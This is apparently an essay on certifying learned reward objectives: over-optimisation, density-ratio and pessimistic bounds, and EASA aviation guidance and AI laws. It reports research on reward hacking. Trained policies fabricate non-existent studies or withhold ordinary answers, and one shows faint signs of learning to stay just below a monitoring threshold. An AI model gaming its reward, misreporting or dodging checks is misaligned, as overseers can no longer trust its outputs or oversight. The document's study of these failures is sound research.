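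Zhao and colleagues describe a similar mistake with self-driving cars, which is to judge safety by how often a human driver takes over from the software. Companies report this rate, and it has fallen. But drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss real dangers, and they may pay less attention as the software improves. Judging safety this way would also reward companies for reducing takeovers instead of accidents.

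A useful definition of failure would be an outcome that people judge unacceptable under a written rule that does not use the learned objective. For the hospital robot, a failure could be any lift that injures a patient. The probability of such a failure is close to quantity (d), the probability of harm in use. The rule would have to specify how long to wait for injuries to appear, and a lift could count as clean only after that time. If the reviewers notice only half of the injuries, a clean record that would otherwise support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate supports only 1 in 500.

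The rule also has to cover inaction, or a robot that refuses every lift would have a perfect record. To decide whether a refusal was a failure, we have to estimate what would have happened if the robot had lifted the patient. Salako and Muhammad face the same problem with their monitor, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. They would use simulation to reconstruct the missing outcome from data logged before the intervention, but warn that the answer depends on the simulation.

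The belief itself may be the hardest part to supply. A reactor engineer can point to similar systems that have run for years, but it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a newly learned objective leads to unacceptable outcomes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. As with the car's safety subsystem, developers could base the belief on a simple device, such as a force limiter that stops a dangerous lift. But the certificate would then cover the robot and its limiter together, and the failure rate could be low even if the learned objective was badly wrong.

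## What the bounds say once a system is optimised against the learned objective

Bounds on a learned objective mostly describe its average error on outcomes collected before the policy is trained. Training then makes high-scoring outcomes more likely, including those that score well by mistake, so the bound can remain true even when the objective is wrong about most of the outcomes the trained policy produces.

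### One bad answer in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are bad, and a reward model gives those answers its top score but ranks all the others correctly. An auditor samples answers from the language model and certifies that the reward model misjudges at most 1% of them. The reward model ranks about 2% of random pairs wrongly, because it makes an error only when exactly one of the two answers is bad.

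The developer then uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling, a simple method that draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 100, the returned answer is good only if all 100 are good. The chance of that is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the system returns a bad answer 63% of the time. The rate of bad answers is 9.6% with n = 10 and above 99.99% with n = 1,000. The certificate is still true, because it concerns answers drawn one at a time.

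Reinforcement learning does the same thing more gradually. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, the model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The learned reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score that favours the third answer. If we set the spurious score to 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table shows the policy that maximises the learned reward minus β times the divergence from the original model.

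| Penalty weight β | Share of the third answer | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.09 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true quality rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they cannot tell from the learned reward alone when true quality starts to fall.

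### The density ratio

There is a general inequality for how much worse things can get. A trained policy π produces each answer with some probability, and the process that generated the data, π₀, produced it with another. The density ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The average error under π is the average under π₀ with each answer's error multiplied by its ratio, so replacing every ratio with the largest one gives

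average error under π ≤ largest density ratio × average error under π₀.

For best-of-n sampling, the largest ratio is at most n, because each of the n draws produces a given answer with its original probability. With best-of-4, an error of 1% can grow to at most 4%, and in the example it grows to 3.9%. With best-of-100, the bound is 100%, which is vacuous. For comparison errors, the ratio is roughly squared, since both answers in a pair come from the new policy.

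Developers can compute the ratio for any answer, because both models assign it a probability. But they can't find the largest ratio, which would require searching all possible answers. The largest ratio will also be huge, since small changes in the probability of each word piece multiply over an answer. If a policy makes each of an answer's 260 word pieces 10% more likely, the ratio for that answer is about e^25, or 70 billion.

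Ratios of this size occur in practice. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites training runs by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio exceeded e^25. At that ratio, the inequality rules nothing out unless the original error is below about 1 in 70 billion, and showing that it is that low would take over 200 billion held-out tests without an error. Ye and colleagues also measured a divergence of 456 between the answers of two Gemma models that differ mainly in size. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, so the largest ratio is at least e^456.

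The divergence itself is easier to work with, because developers can estimate it from samples. If training raises the share of bad answers from p to q, the divergence must be at least

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

When 1% of the original answers are bad, this share can grow to 8% at a divergence of 0.1, 36% at a divergence of 1, and 100% at a divergence of 4.6. To be sure that a policy at a divergence of 10 gives bad answers less than half the time, the developer would need to know that the original share was below about 5 in 10 billion.

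These figures assume that all the divergence produced by training comes from making the bad answers more likely. The actual share may be smaller and has to be measured.

### The confidence ellipsoid

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) examine which errors in the learned reward remain possible given the human comparisons used to fit it. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. People compare n pairs of answers, and the developer fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry model.

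Let Δ be the difference between the fitted weights and the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

The matrix Σ is a summary of the comparisons people made. It is calculated by taking the difference between the two answers' feature vectors in each pair, multiplying that difference by its own transpose, and averaging over all pairs. B is the maximum length of the weight vector, λ is a small number the analyst chooses, I is the identity matrix, and γ is smaller when rewards can differ more.

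The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the best fit, narrow in directions where the compared answers often differed and long in directions where they rarely did. If every pair in the data differed in tone but not in accuracy, a million more such pairs would give a precise estimate of the weight on tone but leave the weight on accuracy as uncertain as before.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the best fit fails no matter how much data there is. Four answers, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. A has two features, B has only the first, D has only the second, and C has neither. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C.

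Comparing A with B gives a very accurate estimate of the second feature's weight, and hence of D's reward. Only the single comparison of B with C gives information about the first feature. B's reward is 1 lower than C's, but under the Bradley–Terry model a person still prefers B 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted weight of the first feature is positive, so a policy that takes the top-scoring answer chooses A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n.

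### Why a pessimistic estimate is safer

The remedy is to score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any weights in the ellipsoid. A and B score low because they depend on the first weight, which is poorly known. D depends only on the second weight, so its score is close to its true value once n is large. Until then, this method may select C, which loses only 0.1.

If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the pessimistic value of any policy is at most its true value. The policy with the highest pessimistic value therefore has a true value at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic value. The selected policy's loss is then at most the difference between the best policy's true and pessimistic values.

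This is a bound on quantity (c), and it depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The comparisons don't have to cover the mistakes that training might find, because pessimism already lowers their scores. A policy trained on the best fit lacks this protection, so every answer that could score highest needs good coverage. If the best policy is poorly covered, the theorem still guarantees a result nearly as good as any well-covered policy.

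Zhu and colleagues simulated the four-answer case with between 10 and 500 comparisons, running 100 simulations for each size. The fitted weights converged in the sense of the inequality, but the policy trained on them continued to perform badly. The loss of the pessimistic policy shrank towards zero.

The theorem doesn't specify the constant C, so an auditor can't use it to compute a certificate. The value of γ is also uncertain. In the four-answer case it is about 1/19 according to the stated result but about 1/288 according to the exponent derived in the proof, which would make the ellipsoid 15 times wider. The features also have to be fixed in advance. For a full neural network, Zhu and colleagues say the method may not be possible to implement directly, and they suggest that the usual divergence penalty acts as a substitute by keeping the policy near the data. Ye and colleagues prove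 a similar theorem that doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but its bound grows with a measure of how poorly the data cover the target policy. Given the ratios above, they expect this measure to become extremely large for real language models.

Cruder forms of pessimism can also make results worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard method of optimising for the worst case reached a lower peak in true reward than ordinary training without pessimism. A lower bound on the reward is useful only if it is low specifically where the learned reward is wrong.

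### Early measurements of over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true reward, and people can't label enough answers to track it through a whole training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, usually called the gold model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

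The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, the curves were

- best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. On the first curve the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and has vanished at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger reward models did better, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, which would be good news for anyone relying on comparison error.

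A learned reward can be wrong without producing this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward keeps rising with the learned one, but more slowly. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real. A fall therefore means that the errors have some structure, such as being concentrated among high-scoring answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes later theoretical work in which the true reward can follow four patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

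*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward.

### Results from 2026

Aouad and colleagues add the amount of data to this picture. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that model, a policy with divergence K from the original, trained on M comparisons, can improve the true reward by at most

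σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part follows from the change of measure used in PAC-Bayes proofs. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about the rest. If p is 1, going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.6σ to 5.2σ.

They tested this with their 70-billion-parameter judge as the gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each one they found the best result of best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. (A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

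The formula suggests limiting the divergence to roughly ln M, which is about 13 for 300,000 comparisons, because going much further brings no assured improvement. However, the formula gives only an upper bound on average improvement, and it assumes a normal distribution, which doesn't account for a rare catastrophic answer with a high score. The limit also doesn't carry over between training methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same effect.

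Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in learned reward was real. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and used the average of two larger reward models as the true reward, with both rewards on a common scale. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the increase in learned reward was not matched by an increase in true reward. In the first run they describe, this share rose from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600. The true reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the divergence penalty.

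Their most troubling result for comparison error involves two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Policies trained on the Qwen model invented details about non-existent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of probes. Policies trained on the Llama model did so much less, but they often explained how to look up the answer to an ordinary factual question instead of giving it. They left 67% or 98% of such questions unanswered, depending on the policy, compared with 10% and 21% before training. An auditor who had certified both reward models at 79.8% accuracy could not have predicted either behaviour from that figure.

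Accuracy still matters. With best-of-64 sampling, the share of the gain that wasn't real fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

Developers also cannot count on the true score levelling off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In a run on medical questions, the true score on a different medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the learned score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The decline was largest on questions unlike those used in training, which real users are likely to ask.

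### Limiting the divergence

The most common response is to keep the policy close to the original model. This works well when the limit on how far the policy can move is tight, as with best-of-4. A penalty with weight β gives a much weaker limit. If training reached the optimum, the odds between two answers whose learned rewards differ by 1 would change by a factor of exp(1/β). Wang and colleagues used β = 0.005, which makes that factor e^200.

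The penalty nevertheless helps in practice. When Wang and colleagues reduced its weight to 0.001 in an exploratory run, true reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. In both cases, choosing the penalty's strength requires a measure of the true reward.

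### Correcting the old labels

In principle, developers can adapt old comparisons to a new policy by weighting each one by the product of its two answers' density ratios. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a reward model trained this way approaches the best available one for the new policy as data accumulate. But the error bound is proportional to the largest weight. If each answer's ratio can reach e^25, a pair's weight can reach e^50.

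The researchers therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns e^50 into 1.05. This keeps training stable, but the guarantee no longer holds. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, their policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training, and it needed no new labels. Much of the improvement may have little to do with the weights. In a separate single run, standard training scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but keeping the old reward model and only measuring the divergence from a more recent policy gave 67.5%.

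### Collecting new labels

New labels on the policy's own answers bring the density ratio back to 1. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, fitting and training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge and new labels for 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, most of all when they trained each reward model on the labels from every round so far. The gains tailed off after three rounds in most variants, and a little over-optimisation remained after four in every variant. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that relabelling slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns.

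We should expect some remainder, because each round labels answers from the policy as it was before that round's training. A bound on the fourth reward model's error covers answers from the third policy, but training against that model produces a fourth policy with a different distribution of answers.

Wang and colleagues checked randomly chosen answers during training, replacing the learned reward with the true one and subtracting a penalty where the learned reward had been much too high. Without checks, the final policy beat the original model in 66.6% of comparisons. Checking 20% of answers with mild penalties raised this to 71.4%, but checking 2% with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%. Checking only answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a threshold worked at least as well as random checks. However, there were faint signs that the policy was learning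 to stay just below the threshold, so an auditor who relies on checks may prefer random ones.

### Which response restores which bound

Testing the finished policy on fresh data removes the density ratio, provided that people supply the labels and nobody trains the policy further. Optimisation can invalidate certificates that average over old outcomes, but a bound that holds for every reward, or for every outcome separately, still holds after training and does not need this test.

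A credible bound on policy loss also still holds after optimisation if the posterior is correct, because the posterior already accounts for the data the developer used to choose the policy. In practice the prior, the features and the model of human choice are approximate, and an optimised policy tends to end up where the approximation is poor. Rankings of the policy's own behaviour can help, as they did for the strong policy in Breakout.

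| Certificate | After optimisation | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound from matched feature counts | still holds for rewards built from the chosen features, in the same environment | nothing needed |
| Error of a reward model on comparisons (held-out, uniform or PAC-Bayes) | holds only for the old answers | a small cap on the density ratio, or new human labels on the final policy's answers |
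| Safety test against a learned cost | still true, but the policy may exploit errors in the cost | human labels on the final policy's answers |
| PAC-Bayes bound on a trained policy's score | already covers the trained policy, if new prompts resemble the old ones | human labels, if the scorer is learned |
| PROWL's bound with a reward certificate U | holds if U is valid for every outcome | nothing needed, but an estimated U must cover the outcomes the new policy produces |
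| Credible bound on policy loss | holds if the prior and the model of choice are right | comparisons that include the policy's own behaviour |
| Conservative Bayesian bound on the failure rate | covers only the version tested | new tests after each round of training |

The tested version has to include every step that selects among answers. An auditor might run 300 clean tests on a model that answers once per prompt and correctly certify a failure rate below 1%. If the developer then deploys the model with best-of-100 sampling, the policy changes even though the weights don't, and its failure rate could be 63%.

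## What regulators ask for

Developers can produce any of these certificates voluntarily, but whether they must depends on the regulator. Civil aviation regulators have gone furthest toward requiring them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a bound on errors on new data among its objectives for machine learning. The laws on general-purpose AI, which cover language models trained on learned rewards, rely mainly on evaluations, published safety plans and incident reports.

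### A generalisation bound as an objective

Aviation engineers estimate failure rates for hardware, which fails at random, but not normally for software. They treat a software error as a development mistake and rely on a disciplined process to prevent it. This works less well for neural networks, because developers can follow the process perfectly and still produce a network that gives the wrong output for an unfamiliar image. In 2021, EASA wrote that "the main challenge" was to guarantee adequate performance on unseen operational data (reported in Aviation Today, 2021).

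Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets out objectives for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). It isn't binding, but companies seeking approval can use it to prepare until formal rules exist. Objective LM-04 is one sentence: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Several other objectives support it.

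| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DM-01 | collect data that match the conditions in which the model will work |
| DM-06 | keep separate data sets for training, validation and testing |
| DM-07 | verify the data throughout, including their completeness, representativeness and labels |
| LM-04 | provide quantifiable generalisation bounds |
| LM-09 | measure the trained model's performance on the test set |
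| LM-14 | check the bounds from LM-04 using the test set |
| SA-01 | assess the safety of the whole system, including anything specific to machine learning |

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error in operation and its error on the training data. A bound states that this gap is below some ε with probability above 1 − δ, over the random draw of the training data. As an example, EASA gives a version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound for n training examples and a class of models with VC dimension d:

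gap < √([d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n).

To limit the gap to 5 percentage points, this formula needs about 3,550 training examples for each unit of VC dimension. A network with a VC dimension of 100,000, which is small by current standards, would need about 355 million labelled examples. (The formula is also slightly too generous. When n equals d and both are large, it limits the gap to about 83%, but some classes of VC dimension d contain a model that fits all d training examples and gets everything else wrong.)

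EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", but it hopes for sharper ones and mentions compression as a possible way to get them. Zhu, Alur and Kang have since shown that compression can work for a language model with 4 billion parameters if the changes to a fixed base model fit into about a kilobyte.

Until sharper bounds are available, EASA points applicants to bounds that they can compute during testing and that don't depend on the model's complexity. In practice, this means an applicant can meet the most theoretical of the objectives with an ordinary held-out test. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 independent test examples are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error is at most 5 percentage points above the measured one. EASA notes one drawback, which is that the applicant needs a large test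 set as well as a training set.

This makes LM-14 harder to interpret. If the applicant used the test set to compute the bound, that test set can't independently check it, so the applicant needs another sample. If the bound comes from theory, the check can expose a false bound but not one that is too loose to be useful. For example, a 2% test error is consistent with a bound of 3% and with a bound of 90%.

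### What counts as good data

Any bound on a model's performance in operation depends on the test data resembling operating conditions. EASA therefore has the applicant declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a camera that helps a pilot land, the domain might specify altitudes, weather, times of day and types of runway.

Completeness means that the data cover the whole domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each condition into intervals, which cuts the domain into boxes, and count the data points in each box. With ten intervals per condition, five conditions give 100,000 boxes and ten give 10 billion, so the method is practical only when there are few conditions.

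Representativeness means that the data are independent draws from the right distribution. EASA suggests checking simple quantities, such as altitude or image brightness, with standard statistical tests of whether two distributions match. It recommends setting the requirements for the test before choosing one, so that applicants can't look for a test their data happen to pass. It also warns that such quantities may not describe an image fully enough, since nobody can list every possible background.

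Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If fog occurs on 1% of flights, a representative set of 10,000 images has about 100 in fog, which may be too few to learn from. A set with 2,000 foggy images covers the domain better, but the overall error rate measured on it doesn't match the rate in operation, so the applicant has to reweight the results.

For safety-related systems, the test set must not share any data points with the training or validation sets, and EASA prefers real data to synthetic data where possible. Applicants should also check the labels for mistakes, because they serve as the model's "ground truth". EASA notes that if the applicant changes the model after seeing the test results, the test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may need a new one.

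The whole scheme depends on the declared domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that developers have no further guidance on how to define this domain and proposes a method for doing so.

### From average error to a safety assessment

EASA suggests measuring error in a way that reflects the hazard, because an error rate doesn't directly show how dangerous a system is. For the landing camera, an error could be a position estimate wrong by enough to endanger the aircraft, rather than by a single pixel. The applicant then adds the measured error to the bound on the gap and uses the sum as an estimate of how often the model will fail. This moves from a prediction error, which resembles quantity (a), towards quantity (d), the probability of harm in use.

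EASA cautions that these errors are averages. Suppose the model errs on 0.1% of images in clear weather and on 10% in fog, and that 4% of images show fog. The average error is about 0.5%, which may look acceptable, but a pilot approaching in fog faces an error rate 20 times that average. EASA also acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to those in safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

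Aviation's required failure rates are another obstacle. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Showing these rates by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent hours without a failure for the first and about 3 billion for the second.

Engineers can lower the reliability required of the model by adding other protections. If the model fails on one approach in 1,000, and an independent monitor misses one in 100 of those failures, a dangerous error gets through on one approach in 100,000. But if fog degrades the performance of both, so that the monitor misses half of the model's failures, the rate is one in 2,000. EASA therefore recommends monitoring the model's output, with a traditional backup system to take over, and says the applicant may have to show that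 the model and its protections are independent.

EASA will initially reject airborne machine-learning components at the two highest of the usual criticality levels, citing limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for some objectives. It also won't yet accept models that keep learning in service, because Issue 02 doesn't cover them. After approval, the operator keeps checking performance against thresholds the applicant set in advance.

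### What the commissioned studies found

EASA developed these objectives partly through two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. The first project, which ended in March 2020, studied a camera-based landing guidance system and investigated how well networks generalise. The project's report is the source of EASA's conclusion that the bounds for large networks are usually too loose. The project also produced the W-shaped process, a development cycle that adds steps for data, training and learning verification to the usual cycle for aviation software.

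The second project, which ended in May 2021, studied a system that detects other aircraft by camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how a guarantee that holds in the laboratory can fail to hold in the aircraft. Engineers often simplify a network so that it runs on the aircraft's hardware, and the simplified network may give different answers. EASA therefore expects developers to test the performance of both the trained model and the version that will fly. Under the same rule, the developer who tested a language model on single answers and then deployed it with best-of-100 sampling would have had to test it with that sampling too.

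Cima and colleagues also correct a passage in the first report that could have led readers to use the test set while choosing between models. They allow applicants to test several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantee no longer holds. They also say that any guarantee requires the system to check during operation whether its input still resembles the development data.

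EASA then commissioned a two-year study from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In its final report of May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, work with three applications:

- A speech recogniser transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong across accents, noise levels and speaking speeds.
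- An inspection system looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- A neural network replaces the lookup tables in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and should reproduce the tables completely.

The first two targets are error rates, and meeting one in a test doesn't certify that the system's true error rate meets it. If the inspection system finds 95 of 100 damaged areas, it meets a 95% target in the test, but the exact 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 10.2%. The smallest test that could certify a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence has 59 damaged areas and allows no misses. A system whose true detection rate is 95% would pass that test only about one time in twenty.

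Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data and drew on more than 80 references, but none of the methods they tried could isolate even some of these factors. Most methods didn't measure either property directly, all of them needed expert interpretation, and those for speech gave no useful results. An applicant can therefore use such methods to organise an argument about the data, but not to produce a number that settles whether the data are complete and representative.

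An update to the first Daedalean project's classification of generalisation bounds includes a reason to be wary of some of them. Certain measures depend on the size of a network's weights, and a smaller value is supposed to indicate better performance on new data. For some of these measures, a smaller value instead correlates with worse performance. A bound based on such a measure could still be true, but an authority that used it to compare two networks would tend to prefer the worse one.

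### From guidance to rules

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 02 as the basis and list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from pilots' licences to drones. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and Level 2 systems, together with acceptable means of compliance, which are methods EASA would recognise as satisfying a specification.

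Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. A general requirement is therefore unlikely to prescribe a particular kind of statistical bound, because some AI systems follow hand-written rules and have no training data. A numerical criterion would fit better among the means of compliance for machine learning.

Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, but it had not yet appeared in September. The final form of LM-04 will not be settled until EASA has answered the comments.

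EASA's recent wording is looser than LM-04's. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verify that a model has the right "generalisation and robustness properties". It also expects evidence that a system works within its declared domain, clearly linked to the safety assessment, but the paper doesn't mention quantifiable bounds. An applicant could answer the suggested question with a measured error rate, while LM-04 calls for a limit that holds with a stated probability.

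In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It comes closer to learned objectives than the current guidance, adding reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. The test in LM-09 works best when someone can label the right answer for each example, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has a reward instead of labels. If the applicant defines an error as a low reward, a bound on the error rate applies to quantity (b), the learned score, so its value as safety evidence depends on how good the reward is.

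### Laws on general-purpose AI

One requirement in the EU's AI Act sounds statistical, but it applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. NPA 2025-07 is meant to implement this part of the Act for aviation.

Providers choose the metrics and thresholds, and the Act sets no confidence level. One failure in 100 tests and 100 failures in 10,000 tests both give a measured failure rate of 1%, but the exact 95% upper limits are 4.7% and 1.2%. A provider could claim to meet a 2% threshold in either case, but only the larger test would support the claim at 95% confidence.

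For general-purpose models, neither the Act, its code of practice nor California's SB 53 prescribes a statistical bound, a confidence level or a test of the learned objective. The closest requirement is in the Act's list of technical documentation, which includes "what the model is designed to optimise for". A developer could correctly answer that the model maximises a reward learned from human comparisons, minus a divergence penalty. That answer would give no evidence that the reward matches what people want.

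The Act requires more of developers whose models pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories estimate how probable and how severe each systemic risk is, but they may express the estimate as a qualitative score such as "moderate". They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for the limits of their evaluations. They also describe how they intend the model to behave, and the code counts a tendency to depart from human intentions as a possible source of risk. An evaluator could compare the model's behaviour with that description, but this would test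 the finished policy rather than the reward used to train it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, and uses outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

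Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Their value as statistical evidence depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, a developer whose framework makes no numerical claims can pass. The auditor would have a definite claim to check if the framework promised, for example, to release a model only when the 95% upper limit on some failure rate is below 0.1%. But SB 53 would bind the developer to such a promise, which gives developers a reason not to make it.

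The difference from aviation makes sense because these laws are mainly about catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. You can learn little about this kind of risk from a sample of ordinary prompts, because someone who wants to misuse a model chooses prompts that ordinary users would never write. Adversarial testers imitate that person, so they can show that a failure exists. But they don't draw their prompts at random from any population, so if they find nothing, the binomial formula doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate.

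### Why the aviation approach carries over only in part

In all three applications in the study by Galibert and colleagues, a held-out error rate measures the quantity that matters, or something close to it, because people can usually determine the right answer. For ACAS Xu, the lookup tables specify the correct output for every entry, so engineers can compare the network with each one and need no statistics for the entries themselves. For aircraft damage, an inspector can settle most disputes by examining the surface. For speech, people can listen to the recording again and agree on the words.

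A reward model has no such reference. Its labels record which answer a person preferred, and those labels can be noisy, mistaken or influenced by style. Checking the labels more carefully wouldn't remove the noise in people's choices. An applicant who met LM-04 and LM-09 for a reward model would have a bound on how well it predicts those choices (quantity (a)), but no bound on policy loss.

A second difference is the operating domain. A landing camera handles a limited set of runways and weather conditions, and it can return control to the pilot when an image falls outside them. A general-purpose language model receives requests on any subject, in any language, from people whose purposes are unknown. Its developer could declare a narrow domain, such as "questions about cooking", but would then need a reliable way to recognise and refuse everything else, which is hard. Most of the model's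 commercial value would also lie outside that domain.

Aviation's bounds also assume that nothing searches for the model's mistakes. Runways don't change in response to a camera's errors, so an error rate from a representative test set remains relevant in service. But training a policy against a reward model does search for the reward model's mistakes. EASA's requirement for separate data sets doesn't address this, because even a fully independent test set of old answers lacks the new ones the policy produces as it trains.

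These differences matter less for a system with a narrow job. The developer of the hospital robot could declare which beds, patient weights and kinds of lift the robot covers, and have it stop and call a nurse in any other situation. If clinicians examined patients after a random sample of lifts, the developer could certify an injury rate for the finished policy, much as EASA envisages. A force limiter would provide the independent protection. A bound on the reward model's error would add little to the safety case, since the injury rate already reflects the effects of the objective the robot learned.

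## Which assumptions an auditor can check

An auditor can usually redo a certificate's arithmetic in minutes, but checking its assumptions takes longer. The auditor can check some against records, such as the size of a file or the date of a decision. Others, such as the accuracy of the labels, the auditor can check by sampling a large population. For a few, such as how people's choices relate to what they want, the auditor has only arguments.

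| How to check | Assumption | Bounds that need it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The change to the model fits into the stated number of bits | PAC-Bayes bounds that count bits | compressed file, decoder and base model |
| Records | The developer fixed the prior before seeing the data | all PAC-Bayes bounds | dated hash of the prior |
| Records | Training didn't use the test data, and the developer reports every attempt | held-out tests | training and test logs |
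| Records | Scores stay within a known range | Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and most PAC-Bayes bounds | scoring code |
| Records | The tests are independent | held-out tests, most PAC-Bayes and conservative Bayesian bounds | the procedure that chose the tests |
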